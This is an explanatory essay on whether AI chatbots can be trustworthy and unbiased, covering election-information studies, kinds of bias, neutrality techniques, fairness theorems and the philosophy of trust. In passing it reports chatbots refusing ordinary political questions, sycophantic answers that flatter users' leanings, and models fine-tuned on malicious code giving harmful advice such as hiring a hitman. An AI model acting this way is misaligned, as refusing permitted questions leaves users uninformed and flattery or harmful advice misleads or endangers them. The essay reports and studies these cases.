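# Whether AI systems can ever be reliably trustworthy and unbiased, and who should decide when that standard is met

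## What it means to call a chatbot trustworthy or unbiased

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learned to produce text from a very large store of existing text. People now ask them questions they once took to a doctor, a lawyer, a newspaper or a well-informed friend. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether the answers deserve that trust and who should decide.

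Much of the disagreement concerns politics. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported for the American polling centre AP-NORC that 21% of US adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the November 2026 ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. The centre polled 2,140 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. These shares are small, but a tenth of American adults is more than 25 million people. The figure is higher when the question is looser. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, cite a March 2026 poll in which 39% of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics at least rarely. Many people also read AI answers without seeking out a chatbot. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report that Google's AI Overviews, the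 AI-written summaries in its search results, reach over two billion users, who may not realise that a machine wrote them.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours one September evening going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. When he brought up immigration in the Senate race, ChatGPT listed several positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, including support for stronger border enforcement. It had found less public material on her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and wrote that it had avoided filling the gap with generic Democratic positions.

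If Johnson had asked whether he could trust ChatGPT's answer, he would have been asking partly about accuracy, such as whether Capito had really supported those measures. He would also have been asking whether the comparison was slanted, which it could be even if every line were true, since it gave a record for only one candidate. He might also have wondered whose interests the answer served, because OpenAI benefits when people enjoy its product. Johnson himself called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that pushes users further the way they already lean, leaving them more confident without having learned much.

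Trustworthiness also depends on whether a chatbot behaves the same from one day to the next. ChatGPT had earlier declined to discuss politics with Johnson at all. Metaxa and Engler run a system that puts the same questions to chatbots every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, it detected a rise in refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5 on questions about abortion. The rate was back to normal a week later, and they cannot say what caused the change. Some variation is also random. Johnson, like most users, asked once, but Metaxa and Engler estimate that a tester must repeat a question fifteen to twenty-five times to get a reliable result.

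### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform as needed, as a climber relies on a rope. On many philosophical accounts, trust also involves an expectation of goodwill or commitment, so a failure counts as a betrayal as well as a malfunction. Boyd (2024), in *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, doubts that a chatbot can be trusted in this sense. A thing is trustworthy if it deserves trust or reliance for a stated purpose, whether or not anyone trusts or relies on it. The claim must include the purpose because a chatbot could be good enough for listing the races on a ballot but not nearly good enough for explaining how to get a rejected ballot counted.

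People can trust an AI system less or more than it deserves. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), pollsters asked adults how likely they were to consider information factual if an AI bot or agent had verified it. Only 9% gave the top rating, and 66% gave the lowest. The poll didn't measure how well AI systems check facts, and there is some evidence that they do it tolerably. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots did better than ordinary search engines against falsehoods spread by foreign states, though AI summaries in search results did worse. People can also trust AI too much, by relying on a confident answer that is wrong.

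### Three meanings of bias

Bias is a systematic departure from a reference point, so a stray mistake doesn't count. Most of the confusion is about the reference point, because people who accuse a chatbot of bias may be using different ones.

One reference point for judging bias is the truth. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested chatbot models from six developers. In June 2026 they asked each model fifteen factual questions about voting in each of ten US states, plus five leading questions built on false or disputed claims, in English and in Spanish. One question concerned how long Arizona voters have to fix the problem when officials cannot match the signature on a mailed ballot. For the 2026 elections, the limit is five calendar days after Election Day, but five of the six models gave an outdated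 rule of five business days, which runs two days longer. Random errors would have fallen on both sides of the correct deadline, but these were all too late, and a voter who relied on them could have missed it.

Bias can also be measured against a standard of equal treatment of groups. Across all six models, de la Fuente and colleagues judged 71% of the English answers to the factual questions accurate and complete, against 55% of the Spanish ones. Every model did worse in Spanish. When asked whether one can vote by mail in a given state, the models gave a full and correct answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. The researchers ran each question only once, so the figures for single models are rough, but the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good also found a gap between the languages in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*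 (2026). Its researchers got a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish and to 14% of the same questions in English.

Finally, political slant is a departure from balance between political sides. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that 66 models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, clustered to the left of the middle of the Swiss parliament. Measuring from the middle of a country's voters instead could give a different result, and answers that are left of centre in Bern might be unremarkable in another capital. The kind of question also matters. When the same researchers gave nine of the models official booklets on actual referendums and asked them to vote, the models came out closer to the centre.

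A chatbot can take a side without being slanted when it is helping with a goal the user has stated. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude for progressive sources and for help voting strategically against a Republican candidate for mayor. In response to that request, Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Slant in the default response, which is what a chatbot says when no one has asked it to take a side or to balance its answer, is different because the user did not choose it. A change in people's views doesn't prove slant either. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) discusses an early-2024 experiment in which talking with several models made people of all political leanings somewhat more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Stray argues that whether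 this shift was acceptable depends on how it happened. Good arguments may properly persuade people, but leaving out key information would make the shift unacceptable.

An answer can avoid one kind of bias and still have another. For example, a reply about a ballot measure to raise a local tax could state the cost to households correctly to the dollar but be slanted because it never mentions what the money would pay for. An answer can also favour no side and still inform the user poorly. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions in English, Meta's model neither confirmed nor refuted the claim 22% of the time, and Google's 18% of the time. Where the claim is false, such a reply leaves the user further from the truth, even though it looks even-handed. Most of the shortfall in Spanish came from answers that were right at the core and favoured no party but left out the deadline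 or exception the voter needed.

Researchers at Forum AI graded four leading chatbots on accuracy, bias and choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The chatbots' answers about elections failed at least one of these tests 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. So more than half of the answers failed a test without containing a factual error. Some critics argue that no chatbot could be free of every kind of bias at once.

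### How a chatbot is made

People make choices at every stage of building a chatbot, and bias of any kind can enter at each.

To build a chatbot, a developer first gathers an enormous amount of text. Training software then has a model predict which fragment of a word comes next, adjusting the model's internal numbers whenever a prediction is wrong. The model can pick up patterns in the text, including political ones, without anyone typing in an opinion. Staff choose the sources, the mix of languages and what to filter out, and Metaxa and Engler point to evidence that this material plays a significant part in a model's political answers. The text also stops at some date, which probably explains why the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek treated the 2026 election cycle as 2025 in 36 of its answers to de la Fuente and colleagues.

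Pretraining produces a good predictor of text but a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, has people or other models rate its attempts, and adjusts it towards the ones that score well. Someone has to write the raters' instructions, which cover when the model should decline a request, whether it should set out both sides, and how readily it should agree with the user. If raters reward agreement, the model becomes too agreeable. The companies describe their political aims differently. Metaxa and Engler quote Anthropic as seeking "political even-handedness", while OpenAI stresses objectivity, and Meta has said it wants its model to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Objectivity and even-handedness are different aims, because a model that is objective about a question on which the evidence is lopsided can fail to be even-handed about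 it.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The developer writes one, and a business that builds a service on the model can write another. Changing a system prompt doesn't require retraining the model, so a chatbot's behaviour can change overnight, and companies don't always disclose these changes.

Many chatbots also search the web before answering, which adds choices about when to search, which pages to retrieve and how much weight to give them. Searching helps. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete. The mix of sources mattered less than one might expect. On the factual questions, OpenAI's model took 95% of its citations from government sites and Google's took 38%, yet these were the two most accurate models, at 89% and 84% in English. The citations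 did show traces of the owners' interests. On the leading questions, 99% of the social media citations from Meta's model were to Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, and 77% of those from Google's model were to YouTube, which Google owns. But answers that cited social media were no less accurate than the rest, and xAI's model never linked to X, its sister platform.

OpenAI's staff had made decisions at each of these points before Johnson read about the Senate race, and he had added his own input by describing his politics. Chatbots increasingly store such details between conversations, so two neighbours with the same ballot may get different answers to the same question. Batista told NPR that the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, which makes it hard to know what biases shape the answers.

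### Four decisions about "good enough"

Calling a chatbot good enough takes four decisions, and nothing requires the same party to make them all.

Someone has to decide what to measure. De la Fuente and colleagues measured accuracy, completeness, sourcing and the gap between languages. They did not test whether a chatbot compares candidates fairly, so the model they ranked first could still have given Johnson a slanted account of his Senate race.

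The result can also depend on details that the measurer decides, such as what counts as an error. De la Fuente and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter following it could run into trouble, for instance by missing a required step. Innovating for the Public Good counted errors in stated facts and found them in 13.9% of a sample of answers on voting logistics in October 2026. Its researchers also found that 5.9% of the same answers could cause a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

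A measurement still needs a threshold, the level of performance at which a system counts as good enough for a stated use. Whether 89% accurate and complete is enough for questions about how to vote depends on what people would otherwise consult, how much harm a wrong answer does and who suffers it. Further testing can inform that judgement, but people have to make it. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, found that following a language model's advice would bring most of their respondents closer to a party that shares their policy views, with the largest gains among people with little formal education or interest in politics. They also found biases in the recommendations that users would find extremely difficult to trace. Two people could accept all of these findings and still disagree about whether the system is good enough, if one cares most about the average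 voter's match and the other thinks hard-to-trace bias has no place in voting advice.

The remaining decision is what happens when a chatbot misses the threshold. The developer might have to publish the result, correct the fault, switch off the feature or pay a fine, or nothing might happen. Page Gardner, founder of Innovating for the Public Good, argues that AI systems that cannot get simple facts straight should not be providing them. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend fixes such as closing the language gap and having chatbots express more doubt where rules have recently changed.

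The candidates for making these decisions are users and the wider public, developers, governments, and independent assessors (bodies that test or audit a system and are neither its developer nor a government regulator). One party can make all four decisions, as when a company designs its own test, runs it, sets the pass mark and chooses whether to release the product. The decisions can also be split, as when a legislature sets the threshold, an outside laboratory runs the tests and a regulator imposes the penalty. American voters had no clear favourite when Fox News asked who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* summarises a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's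 ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly.

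## The case that no chatbot can be free of bias

Three arguments support the claim that no chatbot can be free of bias. The first, from political philosophy, is that nobody can be neutral between political sides. The second is that language models will absorb society's stereotypes because of how they learn. The third is a theorem showing that it is impossible, except in special cases, to treat two groups equally in several respects at once. Only the third is a proof, and it covers the narrowest set of uses.

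### Political neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no human or machine can be fully politically neutral, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Neutrality itself rests on values. A chatbot that politely sets out both sides of a dispute is acting on a commitment to tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. The political spectrum also has no neutral point. Even a moderate position, such as allowing abortion up to a certain week, is one that people on both sides oppose. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. If a chatbot declines to discuss a ballot measure, the campaign with more money for advertising probably gains. Nobody can fully check whether an answer was neutral, since its effects are uncertain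 and the intentions behind it are hidden.

Some researchers consider neutrality impossible at present because the people who choose the text a model learns from and the people who rate its answers bring their own leanings. A model also picks its words partly at random, so even one that is balanced on average can give a particular user a slanted answer.

Together these reasons rule out an answer that is neutral in every sense. But they concern different senses of neutrality, namely neutral values, a neutral position and neutral effects, so a developer who chooses one sense and states it avoids several of the objections. For example, Stray proposes maximum equal approval, a standard based on whether people on each side think an answer fairly includes their view. Developers can check that with a survey, even though no survey could trace all of the answer's effects. Fisher and colleagues similarly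 accept that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, in which nobody justifies a rule by claiming that one way of life is better than another, provided one admits that this too rests on values such as tolerance.

They also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. It respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and it suits questions where nobody can be sure who is right. But many users prefer a chatbot that shares their opinions, and American companies have free speech rights. The most serious worry is that if one side of a dispute relies more heavily on misinformation, a chatbot that gives both sides equal weight will pass on more falsehoods.

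Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques that developers can still use to bring chatbots closer to neutrality, though each has a drawback. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". One chatbot can be much more neutral than another even if neither is perfectly neutral.

Four of the techniques apply to a single answer:

- **Refusal.** The chatbot declines to answer. This is safe and easy to understand, but it frustrates users and may keep them from learning what their legal rights are. A chatbot that refuses questions from only one side also becomes biased overall.
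- **Avoidance.** The chatbot offers a related fact instead. Asked what share of a budget should go to schools, it might reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. The user learns a little, but the choice of fact can carry a slant. Quoting the current share may look like an endorsement of it.
- **Reasonable pluralism.** The chatbot sets out every reasonable viewpoint, an idea that comes from the philosopher John Rawls. Users get the widest range of information, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. The answers also grow long, and a poorly supported view can look as credible as a strong one.
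- **Output transparency.** The chatbot takes a side and labels its answer as biased. The label helps users interpret the answer, but the biased content can still do harm.

Three more apply to a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. Under uniform neutrality, it treats all users, and all the politicians they ask about, the same way. Under reflective neutrality, it mirrors each user's politics. No chatbot can do both. Uniform neutrality would give Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter who told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican, the same comparison of Senate candidates as a Democratic neighbour, ignoring what he said he wanted. Reflective neutrality would give him a more Republican comparison, which may entrench what he already believes. Uniformity is also hard to achieve. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of 11 models, found that their political neutrality shifts with the language of the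 prompt.

The remaining technique for a whole system is transparency, in which the developer publishes the chatbot's known leanings. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label", with separate versions for different countries and languages. Users could then choose a chatbot to suit their purpose, but studies have found that biased models influence even people who know about the bias. Fisher and colleagues admit that choosing who sets the label's criteria is itself a political decision.

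The eighth technique applies to the whole chatbot market. Newspapers with different slants can together give readers a balanced picture, and chatbots with different slants might do the same. This works only if users know the slants and consult more than one chatbot. The slants must also differ, but Fisher and colleagues cite research in which most models leaned the same way.

The team questioned ten models from 2024 and early 2025, all now superseded, to see which of the four single-answer techniques chatbots already used. The questions covered voting, human rights, conspiracy theories, harmful requests and 150 political topics, each phrased in up to 20 ways. On the political topics, OpenAI's GPT-4o set out several viewpoints 99% of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98% and DeepSeek's R1 69%. R1 took a side without saying so in 21% of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 8%.

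These figures are rougher than they look, because GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own. Human checkers agreed with its grades 75% of the time on average, but only 50% on the human rights questions. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, concludes more broadly that open-source models, which anyone can download, are more politically biased. That conclusion depends heavily on R1 and Llama. The open model OLMo 2 took a side without labelling it in 2% of its answers on political topics, the same as Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Pro and less than the 6% for OpenAI's closed GPT-4o mini.

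The test also involved value judgements, because the researchers had to decide which questions deserved a balanced answer. They wanted direct answers on statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet did poorly because it set out several viewpoints 69% of the time. But the declaration includes a right to paid holidays, and someone who thinks governments should leave that to employers might well prefer Claude's approach.

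### Learning from text

Philip Resnik, a linguist at the University of Maryland, makes a different argument in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024; final version 2025). He is concerned with harmful bias, where a model's output depends on information it would be wrong to use. He does not object to every predisposition, since nothing could learn without some.

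His main example is the word "nurse". He says that nurses work in healthcare, that their work clothes are often blue, and that most of them would probably wear a dress to a formal event. The first statement is true by definition, while the other two are true only because of how society happens to be. Using blue clothes to guess who works on a hospital ward is harmless, but using a dress to guess that a woman at a party is a nurse, and that the man beside her is not, is a stereotype. All three patterns appear in text in the same way, as words that tend to occur near one another.

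Training gives a language model no reason to treat fair and unfair patterns differently, because the penalty it is trained to reduce does not depend on fairness. For each word in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the next word after some phrase about a nurse is "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average penalty of about 0.33, while a model that assigns 50% to each has an average penalty of about 0.69. Training therefore pushes the model towards the lopsided probabilities, just as it pushes the model to expect "hospital" near "nurse" more often than "theatre".

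Deleting the offending sentences would not be enough, because models also learn indirect connections. Resnik points out that *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae rarely appear together, but both appear near the word "outnumbered", so a model can link them. In the same way, it can connect a job with a gender through long chains of other words.

Resnik thinks that post-training, in which people rate the model's answers, can only partly correct these patterns. The raters have biases too, and developers choose the raters and write their instructions. Norms also change, sometimes within weeks. The training method penalises the model for moving too far from its original state, because a model that does so can lose useful knowledge and start producing gibberish. Nobody can see clearly what post-training has changed inside the model.

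Resnik cites two experiments. Hofmann and colleagues found that models which described African Americans in positive terms when asked directly still showed prejudice against people who wrote in an African American dialect. Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious computer code, and the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated matters, including a suggestion that an unhappy spouse hire a hitman. "You fix it here, and then it pops up there," Resnik says of this pattern in the University of Maryland's *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems Whack-a-Mole Style*.

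Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, doubts the argument's central step, that models cannot tell definitions from statistical generalisations. There is some reason to share his doubt, because although people write "she" after "nurse", they also write that one shouldn't assume a nurse is a woman, and a model learns from those sentences too. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) mentions an experiment in which models did much better on tests of bias and discrimination after researchers simply instructed them to avoid harmful outputs. Resnik would answer that good behaviour in reply to a direct question doesn't show that the underlying pattern has gone, and the dialect experiment supports him.

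He acknowledges that he offers no proof that models fail to learn the distinction. He also looked for systematic studies of real-world harm from biased language models and found very few. Almost all the evidence comes from laboratory tests. His conclusion depends on models learning meaning only from a vast and largely unselected body of human text, and he accepts that it could change if that changes. He would prefer models whose internal structure separates a word's settled meaning from what people happen to associate with it.

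The argument is strongest against the idea that more text and better prediction will remove bias on their own. A model that learns only to predict will reproduce regrettable patterns as faithfully as harmless ones, so someone has to judge which are which. Resnik gives good reasons to expect that such corrections will be incomplete, but he does not show that the remaining bias must be large enough to matter in every use.

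### When fair rules conflict

The third argument concerns systems that sort people, such as a chatbot that screens job applications. It grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both sides could be right, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect rating that is equally reliable for both must have unequal error rates.

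Suppose a city uses a chatbot to read applications for a housing grant. The chatbot flags applicants who seem ineligible, and officials delay those applications for weeks while they check them. The city receives 1,000 applications from each of two districts, Northside and Southside. In Northside, 500 of the applicants are ineligible, and in Southside, 200 are. The chatbot catches 80% of the ineligible applicants in each district, and 80% of its flags are correct in each district. By both measures, it treats the districts equally.

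| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (80% of the ineligible) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags (80% of them correct) | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| Eligible applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Share of eligible applicants flagged | 20% | 5% |

An eligible applicant from Northside is four times as likely to face a delay as one from Southside, although the chatbot is equally accurate for both groups by the other two measures.

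The general formula takes only a few steps. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that is truly ineligible. Let *c* be the share of those people that the chatbot catches, and *v* the share of its flags that are correct. In a group of *N* people, the chatbot makes *c* × *p* × *N* correct flags. Every correct flag comes with (1 − *v*)/*v* false ones on average, and (1 − *p*) × *N* people are eligible. Dividing the false flags by the eligible people gives the false alarm rate:

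false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

If a tool flags the same share of reoffenders in two groups, and its flags are correct equally often in both, but the groups reoffend at different rates, then its false alarm rate (the share of non-reoffenders it flags) must also differ between them. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the tool could not be equal on all three measures.

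The city could equalize a different measure, but another would then become unequal. If it cut Northside's false alarm rate to 5% while still catching 80% of ineligible applicants there, 94% of Northside's flags would be correct, compared with 80% of Southside's. If it cut the rate to 5% and kept 80% of Northside's flags correct, the chatbot would catch only 20% of ineligible applicants there.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for systems that give each person a score. Suppose the chatbot estimates each applicant's probability of being ineligible, and the estimates are accurate within each district, so that 30% of the people it scores at 0.3 are ineligible. The scores must then add up to 500 in Northside and 200 in Southside. Suppose also that the average score for eligible people is *x* in both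 districts, and the average for ineligible people is *y* in both. Then 500*x* + 500*y* = 500 in Northside, and 800*x* + 200*y* = 200 in Southside. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the chatbot never makes a mistake.

All three conditions can be met only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Equal base rates make fairness possible but don't guarantee it, since a chatbot could still make more errors for one group.

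Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the theorem matters less in practice because few people insist on exact equality. They found that if gaps of up to five percentage points are accepted on each measure, many combinations of error rates satisfy all three conditions when base rates differ by less than 20 points. Base rates in the housing example differ by 30 points, but greater accuracy helps there too. If 95% of the chatbot's flags were correct and it still caught the same 80%, false alarms would fall to about 4% in Northside and 1% in Southside. That difference is within the five-point limit, though the Northside rate would still be four times as high.

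Their tests on five real datasets gave mixed results. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates for men and women differed by about 3 points, they could satisfy all the conditions however many people the system flagged. For a Ukrainian language exam, where the rates differed by about 6 points, they could never satisfy all of them. The tests were also easier than real use, because the researchers used the known outcomes to check whether a suitable list of people existed. A working system has to find that list before the outcomes are known.

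The theorem applies only when a chatbot sorts people or estimates their chances, and it has no direct bearing on whether a summary of a tax debate is slanted. Anthis and colleagues claim more broadly that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair across all its uses. A bank may have to ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know a patient's, so removing this information from a model would help with one task and harm the other. Hiding personal traits is also difficult, because models can infer a writer's age or location from ordinary text. And a system built from fair parts may still be unfair. The researchers say they did not develop these claims mathematically, and they leave open how much of a fairness standard a model could meet. They recommend testing each use separately.

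### From imperfect to unacceptable

Even if all three arguments succeeded, they would show only that no chatbot is perfectly unbiased. To conclude that none is acceptably unbiased, one would also have to believe that any bias is too much. Hardly anyone applies that rule to people. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies equally to human decision-makers, so a judge setting bail for two groups with different rates of reoffending faces the same conflict as COMPAS. Most of the philosophical objections to political neutrality also apply to newspaper editors, who cannot choose which stories to run without starting from some position. Wikipedia asks its contributors to write from a "neutral point of view", which in practice means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. The contributors have opinions and constantly argue about them, but Stray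 considers the policy successful enough to use as a model for AI.

Resnik rejects the reply that people are biased too. He argues that societies have long experience of human prejudice and have learned to anticipate it. Many Black parents in the United States, for example, teach their children what to expect from the police. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, whose biases can turn up in unexpected places. He also notes that a model's bias comes partly from its design, which is easier to change than a society.

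Those are good reasons to demand more of chatbots, but they don't justify demanding perfection. Resnik himself compares AI with toaster ovens, which American shops sell only with a safety label, and with new drugs, which companies delay or abandon when early tests suggest harm. A toaster that meets the standard for a safety label can still burn someone, and regulators approve many drugs with known side effects. However, confidence in a drug depends partly on understanding how it works, and researchers understand much less about what happens inside a language model. A chatbot could therefore pass every test anyone has thought of and still have a bias that nobody looked for.

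Courts and publishers also have safeguards against individual bias that are harder to apply to chatbots. Judges give reasons for their rulings, which a higher court can overturn. Newspapers print corrections. Anyone can see who changed what in a Wikipedia article. A chatbot's answer usually reaches one person in private, so if it is slanted, nobody else may ever see it. A popular chatbot can also repeat the same slant to millions of people, whereas a prejudiced judge affects the people in one courtroom, and the judge next door may have different prejudices.

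Chatbots are at least much easier to test for bias than human judges. A researcher can send the same application to a chatbot a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name, and count how often the result changes. A judge would refuse to review that many copies or would soon notice the pattern. The developer can then adjust the model, but each new version needs to be tested again.

Whether a known bias is tolerable depends on what happens to the people it disadvantages. If the housing chatbot's flags were 95% correct, about 21 eligible applicants from Northside and 8 from Southside would still face delays. A city might reasonably accept these numbers if a clerk corrected each mistake within a day and the old paper system had been worse, but not if a flag meant losing the grant with no appeal.

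## The case that a machine can be relied on but not trusted

Suppose the city in the housing example tested its chatbot, judged the remaining errors tolerable and told applicants that they could trust it. Many philosophers would object to the word "trust", however good the test results were. They hold that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust one, because only a person, or perhaps an organisation, can live up to trust. Others see no good reason to limit the word to human relationships. The dispute is partly about language, but it affects what a developer has to show before calling a chatbot trustworthy, and who is responsible for the harm when it fails.

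### What trust adds to reliance

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) drew the distinction between reliance and trust that most later writers start from. In one of her examples, someone has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop, and customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there. They may count on security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit, without trusting anyone. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier writes. To trust the shopkeeper, the customers must also count on his good will, meaning that he wants them not to come to harm.

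Trust can also be betrayed in a way that mere reliance cannot. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting that another person could harm you through ill will or indifference, but not expecting them to.

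Later philosophers mostly kept the distinction but disagreed about what trust adds to reliance. Karen Jones argued in 1996 that it adds an expectation that the other person will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her conclusion that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She counted firms and government bodies as agents, but not ordinary machinery.

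Katherine Hawley argued that commitment, rather than goodwill, separates trust from reliance. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you are relying on the colleague, and you have no complaint on a day when there are none. But if you regularly eat together and the colleague has told you what tomorrow's lunch will be, you could reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology if the colleague then brings nothing. Motives make no difference on Hawley's account, so someone who keeps commitments grudgingly can still be trustworthy.

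Onora O'Neill also doubted that trust requires goodwill. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* cites her observation that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. O'Neill pointed out that people often trust deceivers and fail to trust those who are honest, so persuading the public to trust chatbots more would be worthwhile only if the chatbots deserved it.

### The argument applied to AI

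The case against trusting a chatbot has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also to expect goodwill from them or hold them to a commitment.
2. A chatbot has no goodwill and cannot make a commitment.
3. Therefore, people can rely on a chatbot but cannot trust it.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI can be relied on but not trusted. He was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to be able to trust AI itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan breaks trust into five parts. The person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it competent, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed if it fails, and expects it to act from goodwill or a commitment to the relationship. He grants that AI can meet the first three conditions but says it fails the last two, because it has no feelings and is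 not an appropriate target for blame.

Some theories treat trust as a prediction based on past behaviour, regardless of motive. AI can be trusted under those theories, but Ryan replies that they describe reliance rather than trust. He borrows an example from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. The staff can predict that he will treat them well, but it would be odd to say they trust him. Trust doesn't require a good record either, since people sometimes make peace treaties with those who have broken their trust before.

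An article in The Conversation reaches the same conclusion from the assurance theory of testimony, which holds that someone who tells you it is raining also takes responsibility for its being true. If the speaker was guessing and happened to be right, you still have a complaint, because they guaranteed something they didn't know. ChatGPT cannot take responsibility, so it offers no guarantee and cannot lie, even when its statements are false. On this view, the chatbots that gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline misinformed them but did not betray their trust.

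The appeal to betrayal is the weakest part of the argument. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that philosophers often misread Baier, who wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". If you ask a stranger the time and get a wrong answer, you have misplaced your trust, but nobody has betrayed you. Betrayal requires a relationship that depends on loyalty, and trust in experts usually involves no such relationship. People often consult a chatbot as they would an expert, so its inability to betray them doesn't prove that they cannot trust it, although it may lack something else that trust requires.

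### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen thinks philosophers have concentrated on one kind of trust and overlooked another, which is a settled habit of not questioning whether something will do its job. People talk of trusting the ground, and of feeling betrayed by it after an earthquake. They still depend on the ground as much as before, but they can no longer put it out of their minds. A novice climber who keeps testing the rope relies on it but doesn't yet trust it, while an experienced climber thinks only about the climb. Nguyen lost this kind of trust in other drivers after a head-on crash, though he thought no worse of their intentions.

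He rejects premise 1 as a description of all trust, but he does not mean to replace Baier's account, because he accepts that some trust involves expectations about another person's attitudes. On his view, people could trust a chatbot as they trust a rope, without trusting it as they trust a friend. *Hinge trust* (Coliva 2025) goes further and treats trust as a basic stance that people take towards objects, their surroundings and each other, rather than as reliance with goodwill or commitment added.

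Boyd doubts that chatbots suit even the unquestioning kind of trust. People stop thinking about an alarm clock because it does only what they set it to do, whereas a chatbot's answers are new each time. But patients cannot predict what a doctor will say either, and Nguyen counts medical advice among the things people accept without question. Patients need to predict only that the advice will be sound. Chatbots make that difficult because their quality varies in ways a user cannot easily see. A Spanish speaker would have had no warning that the models in the voting study did worse in Spanish.

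Nguyen explains how people come to trust machines, but not when they should. He considers this trust indispensable, since nobody has time to check everything, but also dangerous. He and his spouse buy whatever is on their shared shopping list in a Google document, so Google could change what they buy by changing the list. He describes gullibility as being too quick to let outside things into one's thinking in this way. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, likewise argues that people do trust objects, though, as the title indicates, they shouldn't. A user who checks a chatbot's citations is relying on it without trusting it in Nguyen's sense, and is usually better off.

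### Trustworthiness as fulfilling a function

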